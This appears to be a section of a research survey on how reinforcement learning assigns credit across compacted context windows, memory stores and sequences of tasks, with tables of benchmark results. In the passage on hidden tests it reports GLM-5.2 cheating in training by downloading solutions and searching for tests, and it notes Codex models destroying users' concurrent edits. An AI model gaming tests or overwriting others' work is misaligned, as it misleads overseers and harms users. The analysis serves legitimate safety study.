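The trainer cuts each attempt into one training sequence per window and gives all of them the same group-relative score, which it can calculate by averaging over attempts or over windows. Suppose one attempt passes after three windows and another fails within one. If the trainer averages over attempts, the mean reward is 0.5 and the scores are +1 and −1. If it averages over windows, the pass counts three times, the mean rises to 0.75, and the scores become about +0.58 and −1.73. Each token in a successful attempt then gets a lower score because the attempt took more windows. SUPO averages over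 attempts, which gave 53 per cent on a set of search questions, compared with 49 per cent for averaging over windows.

SUPO also excludes from the update any attempt that reaches the limit on steps or summaries without giving an answer. Otherwise the attempt would count as a failure, and training would discourage any good summaries it contained. When Lu and colleagues removed this rule, agents increasingly finished within a single window, and accuracy on the search questions was 44 per cent. Cursor tried the rule at small scale, saw no benefit and left it out. Its agents seldom reach the limit because they summarise before they get there.

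The gain over ordinary group-relative training was much larger on BrowseComp-Plus, the set of search questions, than on CodeGym, a collection of function-calling puzzles. On CodeGym, agents with eight windows of 4,000 tokens solved 47.7 per cent, while agents with a single window of 32,000 solved 44.5 per cent. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents with three windows of 64,000 tokens scored 53 per cent, while agents with one window of that size scored 39 per cent. The CodeGym comparison is fairer because both agents had the same total context. On BrowseComp-Plus, the summarising agent had three times as much context as the other and made about 19 tool calls per question, compared with 7. That test also had only 100 questions.

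The search agents were trained with at most two summaries per question, but when Lu and colleagues raised the limit after training, to as many as 23, accuracy rose to 60 per cent. No reward in training had spanned that many context windows. A skill learned over a few windows can evidently work over many more, which matters when inferring how an agent was trained from how long it can keep working.

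### Adjusting for length and distance

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CompactionRL* that group-relative training works poorly for these chains. Some attempts compact more often than others, and a group has to wait for its slowest attempt while the model's weights keep changing. Later windows also start from different summaries, and a single score for the whole attempt doesn't account for how promising each starting point was. They returned to PPO, an older policy-gradient method that uses a critic, and ran one attempt per task. Their agent compacts when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in its context window, normally keeps its two latest turns word for word, and can compact up to three times.

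Researchers then had to correct two distortions that arise when a trainer averages the loss within each segment and then gives the segments equal weight. If a stretch of work runs to 60,000 tokens and the summary after it to 1,000, a token in the summary has sixty times the influence of a token in the work. An attempt that compacts more often also counts for more, because it produces more segments. Token-level normalisation removes both effects by dividing the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the batch, so that every token has the same weight.

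The second distortion concerns distance. If V(x) is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come from context x, its error at one step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

Generalised advantage estimation, a standard way to turn these errors into credit, adds up the later ones with a weight that shrinks at every token:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast a reward's weight shrinks with distance. But the trainer processes each segment separately and places the final reward at the end of every one, so work in the first window appears to come right before the outcome even when several windows separate them. CompactionRL corrects this by multiplying each segment's result by (γλ)ᴺ, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments. The reward's weight then reflects its actual distance from the work.

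Li and colleagues set γ to 1, which leaves the return itself undiscounted, and λ to 1 − 1/(1.5l), where l is the length of the response. The final reward keeps about 51 per cent of its weight at a distance of l tokens and about 7 per cent at 4l tokens. Tokens earlier in the chain therefore receive less credit, whereas Composer's final reward applies to every token.

The correction is an approximation, as its inventors acknowledge. It shrinks everything in an early segment, including errors that the critic registered at once. An exact calculation would pass errors back from later segments to earlier ones. The critic could then directly measure whether a summary did harm by comparing the prospects just before it with those just after. But the exact calculation would prevent the trainer from processing segments in parallel, so the inventors chose the approximation.

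They tested GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and on all of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs, with compaction on in every test.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Reinforcement learning in one window | 62.5 | 23.6 |
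| Compaction in training, but no reward for summaries | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |
| CompactionRL without token-level normalisation | 60.0 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL without the distance correction | 63.0 | 22.5 |

The full method gained 6.6 points on the first benchmark and 4.9 on the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced 2.7 and 2.3 of those points. Rewarding the summaries accounts for 1.9 and 4.5, the differences between the third and fourth rows. Several scores varied by two points or more between runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. The drop without token-level normalisation is clearer because it removed almost the entire gain.

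Results on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, support the view that agents need to train under the conditions in which they will be used. Training in a single window raised the model's SWE-bench score from 47.3 to 52.5 when it was also tested in a single window. With compaction on, the same training lowered the score from 50.5 to 48.2, while CompactionRL raised it to 56.0. Conversely, when the larger model was tested in one window of 160,000 tokens without compaction, it scored 61.8 after CompactionRL and 64.0 after training in such a window. Much of what the model learned from CompactionRL was therefore specific to working from summaries.

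Z.ai has since used CompactionRL in training GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a similar reason for Z.ai's return to a critic: attempts had become so long that the team split them into pieces, which made group averages hard to compute.

### Letting the agent decide when to compact

Compaction triggered by a length limit can interrupt an agent in the middle of an investigation, when it still needs the evidence in its context. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters. The model solved 30.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with its full history and 28.8 per cent with forced compaction at 16,000 tokens. CompactionRL, retested under the same limit, reached 32.7 per cent, a smaller gain than Li and colleagues had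 found on the GLM models.

AutoCompact gives the agent a command for compacting its context at any point, for instance after finding the cause of a bug and before fixing it. The base model hardly ever used the command, even with instructions on when to do so. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, correct it as it worked. The stronger model replaced badly timed compactions, faulty summaries, and first steps after a summary that ignored its contents, and the agent continued from the corrected version. Training on 1,052 of these runs by imitation brought the score to 32.2 per cent. Group-relative training with pass or fail as the only reward brought it to 39.6 per cent.

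Some of that last jump probably comes from better coding rather than compaction, because the 30.4 per cent baseline had no such reinforcement learning. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues ran the trained agent with a harness that ignored its requests to compact. Its score fell, most noticeably under tight spending limits, so compaction accounts for part of the gain. In this method the agent chooses when to end a window, and the final reward reinforces that choice along with the summary and the work that follows.

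### What OpenAI has disclosed

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was its first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". The model compacts its session each time it nears the context limit until the task is done, which lets it work over millions of tokens. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how training assigns credit across the windows, so it is unclear whether it rewards summaries as Cursor does.

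OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models had been more likely to destroy data when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. The longer an agent works alone, the more often other people will change things around it, and a reward based only on the finished code could fail to reflect how the agent treated their changes.

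Training for compaction soon spread beyond the specialised coding models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* describes GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as the "first mainline model trained to support compaction".

### Lost facts and thinly spread rewards

Once a summary replaces the history, the agent loses anything the summary omits unless it can find it again in the files. To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues used the same model for the agent throughout and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved between 49.0 and 55.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, depending on the summariser.

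In one puzzle from the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the agent had to compare the heights of thirteen students, two at a time, and count the pairs in which the later student was taller. Before training, its summary recorded a count of 28 but not which pairs it had already compared, and because of that small omission the agent could not continue in the next window. After training, the summary gave a count of 41 and named the next pair to compare. The count is correct for resuming at that pair, although the summary misstates which pair came just before it.

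Errors in a summary can do more harm than omissions. In weaker summaries, Li and colleagues found wrong diagnoses of failed tests, temporary debugging changes presented as the final solution, and claims that the work was complete when it still broke an explicit requirement. In one case, an agent without compaction training summarised an old database failure as if it were current, although a later test had passed. It then kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. CompactionRL reduced such errors but did not eliminate them. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, gave its summaries an average score of 3.52 out of 5, compared with 3.30 after training without compaction, and the share of scores between 0 and 2 fell from 22.2 to 11.9 per cent.

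A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information about an attempt that may contain thousands of actions, so the reward gives little help in finding the fault. Methods that spread one score over the whole chain reinforce a misleading summary in a passing run, just as they reinforce wasted commands. Such errors average out over repeated attempts, but long attempts take the most time and compute to repeat. A critic can make finer distinctions, but CompactionRL's critic still scores each summary by the final result rather than by how the agent's chance of success changed when the summary replaced the history.

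A pass-or-fail reward at the end of a long attempt also reinforces any shortcut that produces a pass. According to The Decoder, Zhipu AI found that GLM-5.2 tried to cheat during training more often than its predecessor, downloading solutions from GitHub and searching the file system for hidden tests. The company added a filter for suspicious commands and a second model that judges the intent behind them. When these detect cheating, the system blocks that one command, returns a dummy response and lets the attempt continue, because aborting long attempts made training unstable. Compaction can carry the results of a shortcut into later context windows. If an agent found the hidden tests in its first window and copied the expected answers into its summary, a pass three windows later would reinforce both the search and the copying.

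### Where credit stops

The published experiments limit how much text a single reward can cover:

| Experiment | Tokens per window | Windows per attempt | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, puzzles | 4,000 | up to 8 | 32,000 |
| Lu and colleagues, search | 64,000 | up to 3 | 192,000 |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air | 80,000 | up to 4 | 320,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | the agent decides | within 50 steps | 32,000 |

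In each of them, credit crosses every window boundary inside the task and stops when the task ends. The whole chain is one episode by Mallen's definition, since its actions share one reward. Compaction therefore makes episodes longer without joining separate ones, and the incentivized episode grows with them. If developers trained an agent on 24-hour tasks, an action in the first hour could earn reward for its effect in the last.

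That gives an agent reason to prepare for its own future within the task. It can benefit several context windows later from a helper script, a careful note, a tidy directory or anything else that makes it more likely to pass. The incentive ends with the final grade. Under this scheme, Composer gains nothing by leaving instructions for whoever opens the repository next, and the effort penalty slightly reduces its reward if it writes them.

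Text can carry over past the point where training stops assigning credit, as summaries did in Froger and colleagues' forty-task sessions, and readers cannot tell from a summary's wording how far credit reaches. A model that has learned to write for "the next assistant" might do so just as readily when that assistant has a different task, although training on single tasks would never have rewarded it for how its notes affected that other task. To reward that effect, developers have to keep the agent's notes after the task ends and count how a later session uses them toward the agent's reward.

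## Rewarding what an agent stores for later sessions

Compaction carries an agent's notes to the end of a task, where the reward stops. A memory store keeps notes across sessions, so an assistant can remember a user's preferences or the quirks of a codebase. Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models to manage these stores. A summary serves the agent's current task, but an agent that stores a note usually doesn't know which future request the note will help with, if any.

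### How a memory store works

A typical store is a list of short entries in a database outside the model's context window. As the model processes a conversation, it can add an entry, update or delete an old one, or do nothing. When the user later asks a question, software retrieves the entries whose text most resembles the question and puts them in the context window.

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a mistake in updating memory. A user named Andrew says that he has adopted a dog named Buddy and, in a later session, that he has adopted another named Scout. An untrained model took the second statement to contradict the first, so it deleted the entry about Buddy and stored one about Scout. Because the new entry was true, the error would show only when someone asked how many dogs Andrew had.

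Memory-R1 was the starting point for much of the later work. Each training example gave the model a partly built store and one new piece of information. The model chose an operation, and a second model with frozen weights answered a question from the resulting store. The reward was 1 if the answer exactly matched the reference. Memory-R1 needed only 152 training questions. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations spread over many sessions, an 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) of 45.0. Mem0, an existing memory system that relies on an untrained model, scored 30.4. However, a version trained to imitate GPT-5's memory operations and answers scored 42.8, so reinforcement learning gained only about two points over imitation.

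In that set-up, each reward judged a single operation. Nothing that the model did to the store afterwards could change the reward.

### One fact and three sessions

Suppose the coding assistant has a memory store. In session 1 the user mentions that the production server runs Python 3.9. In session 2 the user says that the test server has moved to Python 3.12 and asks for an unrelated change. In session 3 the user asks for a script to run in production, and the tests pass only if it works on Python 3.9. Storing the production server's version earns nothing in the first two sessions and 1 point in the third.

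Trainers usually charge for storage, because otherwise the safest policy is to store everything. Say that an entry costs 0.01 points and that a fact of this kind turns out to matter in one conversation out of twenty. If the reward in session 3 has weight w in the update for session 1, storing the fact has an expected return of

0.05w − 0.01

If credit ends with the session, w is 0 and the agent learns to store nothing. Storing is worthwhile only when w is above 0.2. A discount factor applied once per session would have to exceed about 0.45, because the reward arrives two sessions later.

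Now suppose the trainer runs all three sessions four times and scores each run against the group:

| Run | Session 1 | Session 2 | Reward in session 3 | Score against the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stores the production version | Stores the test version separately | 1 | +1 |
| B | Stores the production version | Overwrites it with the test version | 0 | −1 |
| C | Stores nothing | Stores the test version separately | 0 | −1 |
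| D | Stores the production version | Stores nothing new | 1 | +1 |

If the trainer applies each run's score to everything in it, the update discourages run B's correct entry in session 1. It also discourages run C's faultless work in session 2, which could not succeed because the fact was already missing.

### Memory-R2's reward

In May 2026, a team with some of the same members took up this problem in *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026). They trained one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to play two roles. As an extractor, it picks single facts out of the conversation, each at most 20 words long and tagged with the turn it came from. As a manager, it compares each fact with similar entries in the store and chooses an operation. During training, a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, answers questions from the store. Its weights stay fixed so that better scores can only come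 from a better store.

The reward for session t is answer quality minus a penalty for excess memory:

R = F1 − λ · excess

The F1 score here is an average over the questions whose evidence lies in session t. If the reference answer is "Python 3.9" and the model answers "production runs Python 3.9", half of the model's words match the reference and no reference words are missing, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The excess is the number of tokens by which the store exceeds its budget, divided by the length of the conversation so far. The budget is a fixed fraction of that length. If that fraction is one fifth and the conversation is 10,000 tokens long, a store of 3,000 tokens is 1,000 over budget, so the excess is 0.1. Of the four values of λ that the researchers tried, 0.3 worked best. At that value, the penalty for this store would be 0.03, equivalent to three points of F1. Models trained with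 no penalty did worse, probably because redundant entries got in the way of useful ones.

### Comparing sessions that start from the same memory

With a memory store, the runs in a group share a starting point only at first, because each run's earlier choices determine how its later sessions start. Memory-R2 therefore makes two kinds of comparison and uses both in each update.

For the global comparison, the trainer runs the whole conversation 16 times and tests each final store on the questions about every session. It scores what the model wrote in session 5, for example, on the questions about session 5, relative to the other 15 runs. The model therefore gains from an entry only if it is still in the store at the end.

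For the local comparison, the trainer picks about half the sessions at random. For each one, it resets the store to its state just before that session in one of the runs, reruns the session four times and asks the questions about it straight away. Four reruns of session 2 from run C's store would all lack the production server's version, so its absence could not make one rerun score lower than another. *MemRSI* (2026) describes a similar remedy, in which all attempts in a group start with the same store and differ only in what the model does in the current session.

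The ordinary comparison is noisy but mostly unbiased, although Yan and colleagues describe it as noisy or biased. Bias is mostly absent for the same reason that inherited gifts did not change what the policy gradient learned in the daily example. In *Learning What to Remember*, Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026) prove a version of this for a model that keeps rewriting a single block of notes. They show that subtracting the value the notes already had leaves the expected update unchanged. Reruns from a shared store are still worthwhile, because a few dozen runs are too few for the noise to average out.

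Memory-R2 creates a different problem by assigning each question to the sessions that contain its evidence. The question about the production server belongs to session 1, so when run B overwrites the entry during session 2, the lower score counts against session 1 even though the error occurred in session 2. The overwriting is scored on questions about session 2, so by these formulas it gets no direct penalty unless a question needs facts from both sessions. The manager's instructions partly compensate by forbidding updates that drop a stored fact and allowing deletions only when new information contradicts the old.

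Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the notes before and after each rewrite. If F(t, j) is the score on task j with the notes as they stood after rewrite t, the gain from that rewrite is

MGₜ = Σ [F(t, j) − F(t − 1, j)], summed over the current task and every later one

In the example, storing the production version in session 1 gains 1 point, because it turns a failure in session 3 into a success. Overwriting it in session 2 gains −1, and leaving it alone gains 0. The trainer then credits each rewrite with its own gain plus the gains of all later rewrites. Run B's first session gets 1 − 1 = 0 and its second gets −1, so the penalty falls on the session that made the mistake. This method requires extra testing, since the trainer has to try every version of the notes on all the remaining tasks.

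They tested this on extracting information from scientific papers, which a model read 1,024 tokens at a time while keeping notes of at most 256 tokens. Training cut the notes from an average of 202 tokens to 43 and raised the F1 score for identifying the papers' main entities from 37.8 to 51.3. The later tasks were later passages of the same paper, so the experiment is better evidence on how to assign credit than on how to serve a returning user.

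### Training on 8, 16 and 32 sessions

Early mistakes in a store affect every later session, so Yan and colleagues lengthened the conversations in stages. They trained on the first 8 sessions for ten passes through the data, then on 16 and on 32 for five passes each. Each later stage started from the previous stage's best model, as measured on a validation conversation. The store grew from 194 entries at the end of the first stage to 483 at the end of the last.

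Memory-R2 was trained on only two LoCoMo conversations, with a total of 328 questions, and tested on seven others. With a 7-billion-parameter model in every role, it reached an F1 of 50.6, compared with 43.1 for Memory-R1. A judge model marked 81 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 62 per cent for Memory-R1. The Memory-R1 figures come from its original publication, which divided the benchmark differently. The judge was told to be generous and accept an answer that "touches on the same topic".

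Comparisons within the study are cleaner, because GPT-OSS-120B answered the questions throughout:

| Version | F1 | Required evidence missing from the store (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.7 | 6.7 |
| Without reruns from a shared store | 46.6 | 10.2 |
| Without the curriculum | 24.1 | 46.5 |
| Without equal weight for long and short outputs | 43.5 | 8.3 |
| Separate weights for extractor and manager | 44.3 | 33.0 |
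| Only the manager trained | 45.3 | 16.1 |
| Only the extractor trained | 28.3 | 56.5 |

The reruns are the study's main invention, but they account for only 3 points of F1. The curriculum's apparent gain of 25 points overstates its benefit. On the validation conversation, a model trained on 32 sessions from the start reached 0.47 before collapsing to 0.27, while one trained with the curriculum settled at around 0.50. Stopping the first model at its peak would have recovered most of the difference. The curriculum clearly prevented the collapse, in which the share of missing evidence rose from under 10 per cent to over 70.

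In the last two rows, the score fell furthest when the manager was left untrained, which suggests that deciding what to do with a fact is harder for a small model than noticing it. The researchers instead conclude that extraction suffers more than management without training.

### Paying a session the average of later scores

*Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) handles the same delay more simply. The agent builds a store from a long stream of text before it sees any questions, and many separate question sessions then share that store. Training produces 16 stores from each stream and tests them all on the same questions. Each memory session that contributed to a store receives as its reward the average score on the questions asked afterwards, plus half the proportion of its own tool calls that were valid.

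If the stream has three sessions and the resulting store answers 80 per cent of the questions, each session gets an outcome reward of 0.8, even if it contributed nothing. This shared reward resembles Composer's single reward for a whole chain of context windows. Unlike Memory-R2's division by evidence, it lowers a session's reward for destroying something that an earlier session stored, because the loss reduces the average they share.

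Across 13 benchmarks the trained agent averaged 75.9, compared with 59.7 for the same agent without reinforcement learning. An agent that had learned to answer questions but built no store averaged 62.6. But on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two benchmarks built from conversations over many sessions, the trained agent scored 46.6 and 51.6, lower than the 54.0 and 59.6 achieved by simply searching the original text. The trained agent could also search the original text when answering, and without that ability its average fell to 57.7. A deployed assistant that has discarded old conversations would score closer to that lower figure.

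### Testing memory at the end of each session

*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives rewards much sooner. Before training, a stronger model reads each session together with related entries from earlier ones and writes questions about it. The trainer tests the store on those questions as soon as the model being trained has processed the session. The reward is the proportion of correct answers, reduced if the model stores far more or far less than an expert model did, and set to zero if the output is malformed. The model keeps four kinds of memory: a user profile, dated events, facts about people and places, and routines. If the questions mostly retrieve dated events, the trainer gives extra weight to the update for those entries.

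In the example, the assistant could earn its point in session 1 if the question writer thought to ask which Python version the production server runs. This removes the delay by basing the reward on a guess about later use instead of actual later use, so nothing that happens in session 3 can change the update for session 1. Carlsmith's reviewer makes the same kind of guess when she gives code a high score because she expects it to be easy to maintain.

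The guess seems to work well for training useful behaviour. Shen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 dialogues, using half for imitation and half for reinforcement learning. With the stores this model built, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 84.2 per cent of LoCoMo questions correctly, more than it did with stores it had built itself.

In October 2026, Tencent presented a publicly released model trained with tests that come soon after storage but cover a slightly longer stretch of conversation. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides conversations into chunks of about ten turns and trains on up to five consecutive chunks at a time, which can come from different sessions. Eight attempts start from copies of the same store. After the last chunk, the trainer asks questions about each chunk and questions that require facts from several. It credits each chunk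 according to how well the answers recover the facts that chunk introduced. Some questions are traps about greetings and other trivia, and the right answer is that the store doesn't contain them.

The best of the eight stores becomes the starting point for the next five chunks, so entries can last through a long conversation, but training doesn't reward or penalise the model for how they affect later groups of chunks. If a wrong entry from one group causes a failure in the next, no update penalises the original mistake. The formula has a term that would credit a chunk for recall scores on later ones, but its discount factor was set to zero because those scores were too noisy.

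Four memory systems averaged 55.5 on a set of benchmarks when this model wrote their entries, compared with 47.7 before it was trained. They averaged 54.6 when Claude Opus 5 wrote the entries. Fei and colleagues trained the model to imitate a larger one before training it with rewards, and did not measure each stage's contribution separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rewards.

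### What deployed models gain from their notes

Commercial agents have memory tools too, and their developers publish some measurements of the benefit. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported an experiment with the deck-building card game Slay the Spire. Access to persistent files improved the model's play three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

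The result is good evidence that Fable 5 uses notes better than its predecessor, but weak evidence that Anthropic trained it to. A stronger player will notice more worth writing down, and a model that reasons better will get more from reading it. Either could produce the result even if no training reward carried over from one session to the next. The figure is also a ratio of two improvements, so it doesn't show how large either one was.

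To show that training had an effect, researchers need to compare two versions of a model that differ in little besides that training. The Memory-R2 experiments include such a comparison. GPT-OSS-120B gave the answers in both cases, and F1 rose from 30.6 to 49.7 when the trained model wrote the store instead of its untrained version. Anthropic has published nothing comparable for Fable 5's notes in its launch announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, but its summary of the training does not specify whether any of this rewarded the model for writing notes, or how many sessions a reward could span. OpenAI has also said little about how it assigns credit across context windows. Tencent has disclosed these details for its memory model, although that model only manages stores and is not a general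 agent.

An agent may also fail to consult the notes it has. Anthropic's list of shortcomings for Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, includes a case in which the model risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution. Training an agent only to write better notes would not fix this.

### How many sessions a reward can span

These methods all aim to make notes useful later, but they differ in how late an event can be and still change the update for an entry:

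| Method | Latest event that can alter the update for an entry |
|---|---|
| Memory-R1 | The answer given right after that one operation |
| MemBuilder | The test at the end of the same session |
| Hy-Memory-30B-A3B | The questions after a group of up to five chunks, or about 50 turns |
| Memory-R2, local comparison | The questions asked right after the same session |
| Memory-R2, global comparison | The questions at the end of the conversation, up to 32 sessions long |
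| Learning to Remember | The last question asked of the finished store |
| Learning What to Remember | The last passage of the same document |

Published training has rewarded entries for results in later sessions, as many as 31 sessions later in Memory-R2's case. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode for an entry in the first session extends to the final test. Methods whose rewards stop earlier also produce entries that are useful much later, because a question asked today can stand in for one that a user might ask next month. As with summaries, an agent's skill at storing useful entries is therefore weak evidence of how far the rewards reached.

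Most of this evidence comes from small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Tencent's model has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion at a time. These models start out making obvious mistakes, such as malformed entries and needless deletions, and some of the improvement comes from fixing them. Claude Opus 5 came within a point of Tencent's trained model without training on Tencent's tasks, so frontier models may have less to gain.

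The rewards are also narrow, since nearly all of them depend on whether a model can answer questions about what someone said earlier. The LoCoMo conversations were complete before training began, so nothing the model stores can change what the speakers say in the next session. The model can earn reward by remembering accurately, but not by steering a user, acquiring access or leaving a helpful script on a server. Training an agent whose notes guide its later actions means scoring the tasks it goes on to perform.

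## Crediting one task for success at later tasks

Researchers started with the simplest case, in which an agent tries the same task several times. They then moved to sequences of related tasks, and in November 2026 Meta published a method that trains an agent on ordinary, unrelated tasks at the end of a long session. These methods all reward some of an agent's actions for results that come after the current attempt or task ends, but they differ widely in how much weight they give those results.

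### Three attempts at one task

Suppose the coding assistant fails to fix the date bug. In ordinary training, a reset would follow. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaMer, a method that instead gives the agent up to three attempts from the same starting point, stopping at the first success. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. This is a form of meta reinforcement learning, in which training gradually changes a model's weights so that it learns quickly from its context.

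If gₙ is the reward from attempt n, the return for the first attempt is

G₁ = g₁ + 0.6g₂ + 0.36g₃

The second attempt gets its own reward plus 0.6 times the third's, and the third gets only its own. Each reflection gets the reward of the attempt that follows it.

Because the run stops at the first success, the agent can't gain by failing on purpose when it could have succeeded, but it can gain by exploring. If its usual approach works 40 per cent of the time and the discount is 0.6, three such attempts have an expected return of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.36 × 0.144, or about 0.596. If the agent instead spent the first attempt finding out how the task works, and then succeeded for certain on the second, its return would be 0.6, which is almost the same. With a discount of 0.9, exploring would return 0.9 and the usual approach about 0.73.

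Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two puzzle games and a simulated online shop. For comparison, they also trained it on single attempts, with 24 separate attempts per task in each update. LaMer used eight runs of three attempts each. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with LaMer and with the best of four single-attempt methods.

| Task | Single-attempt training, first try | LaMer, first try | Single-attempt training, within three tries | LaMer, within three tries |
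|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

Within three tries, LaMer gained about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract gives 11, 14 and 19, with the last two the wrong way round.)

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer's first attempts were worse than those of the comparison model. LaMer may have given up some immediate success for better later attempts, or it may have had too little practice at first attempts, since it trained on only eight per task in each update and the comparison model trained on 24. The experiments with other discounts are slightly more informative. LaMer did best on Sokoban and Webshop with intermediate values such as 0.6, and on MineSweeper with about 0.9. The MineSweeper board is hidden at the start, so what an agent learns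 from a failed attempt helps a lot on the next one.

Two groups soon changed the reward. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, dropped the discount and gave each run of three attempts a single reward equal to its number of successes. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on five games and tested it on others. On its third attempt at one of these, the code-breaking game Mastermind, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent after single-attempt training and 27 per cent with no further training. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, rewarded each attempt for its improvement over the one before. Without a discount, those improvements would add up to the final attempt's score, so early success would not count. They used a discount of 0.6, which gives a success on the first attempt a weight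 of 0.4 in that attempt's return. MAGE's success on Sokoban rose from 40.6 per cent on the first attempt to 77.3 per cent on the last. It also reached 100 per cent on Webshop, against 70.3 for LaMer, but that comparison probably overstates MAGE's advantage, because Jiang and colleagues had got 89.1 per cent from LaMer in only three attempts.

### Different tasks with something in common

Users are more likely to bring a series of different requests about one codebase or company than to ask for exactly the same thing three times. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents for that situation in *Connect the Dots*. In their simplest environment, a game on a frozen lake, the agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. It has four buttons that move it up, down, left and right, but it isn't told which button does what. The assignment is random for each environment but stays the same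 through a sequence of four maps. An agent that starts next to three holes can only guess, and it falls in three times out of four.

After each map, the agent rewrites a short hint that it will see on the next one. The return for a task is the plain average of its own reward and those of all later tasks. For the first of four maps that is

(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

and for the third it is (r₃ + r₄) / 2. A hint earns only a small reward of its own, for being in the right format, so nearly all of its credit comes from the maps that follow.

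Training raised Qwen3-8B's success on the first map from 18 to 45 per cent and on the fourth from 28 to 76 per cent. The advantage from three maps of experience therefore grew from 10 percentage points to 31. The pattern held on larger maps and in sequences of eight. Chen and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on simulated science and engineering problems, such as inferring a physical system's equation from samples. It performed almost as well as Qwen3.8-Max, a newer frontier model.

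The experiments are weaker evidence about why the agent explores. It was told to balance exploring with solving, and that what it learned could help with similar tasks later. The main comparisons are also between trained and untrained models, so they don't separate the effect of practice at using hints from the effect of credit for later tasks. On simulated terminal commands, which the 8-billion-parameter model had never trained on, its scores rose after training but were no higher late in a sequence than early, so the gain did not come from learning across tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect that those tasks had too little in common.

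*SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates credit for solving a task from credit for writing notes to use in later tasks. The agent works through three related tasks and revises a page of notes after the first and second. It is credited for solving a task only with that task's reward, and for revising the notes only with the rewards of later tasks, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per task. The notes written after the first task therefore get 0.6r₂ + 0.36r₃, where r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the second and third tasks. As a result, training never rewards the agent for using part of one task to gather information for the next.

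Developers can apparently confine downstream credit to the notes without an obvious loss in performance. With Qwen3-4B, an agent trained this way solved 84.4 per cent of Webshop tasks, against 77.3 per cent for the best single-task method, and 54.6 per cent of a set of science experiments, against 46.1 per cent. When Lu, Yao and colleagues let it retry the same task, it matched or beat a LaMer agent that had trained on retries. Its score on household chores rose with the length of the sequence, from 83.6 per cent with two tasks to 87.5 per cent with six, though the difference is only five of the 128 tasks tested.

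### Forty ordinary tasks without a reset

The lake game rewards remembering by design. To see what happens with ordinary work, Froger and colleagues removed the reset between tasks in two existing benchmarks. They ran 255 GAIA2 errands in 20 sessions and 420 SWE-Bench Pro issues in 11 sessions, one for each repository. They kept the tasks and graders unchanged, so they could compare each result with the same model's result on the same task from a fresh start. The difference is the sequential gap, which is negative when a model does worse in a long session.

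To make the comparison fair, the researchers ordered the GAIA2 tasks so that doing one correctly never made a later one impossible, and dropped 65 that would not fit. They deliberately let the agent's mistakes persist, so if it deleted the wrong contact, the contact stayed deleted.

The table shows the average success rate from a fresh start, followed by the sequential gap in percentage points.

| Model | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
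|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 87.6 (−1.4) | 83.2 (−3.0) | 51.0 (−0.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 (+1.9) | 70.9 (−2.7) | 53.8 (−0.2) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 (−5.3) | 70.1 (−6.3) | 50.4 (−6.1) |

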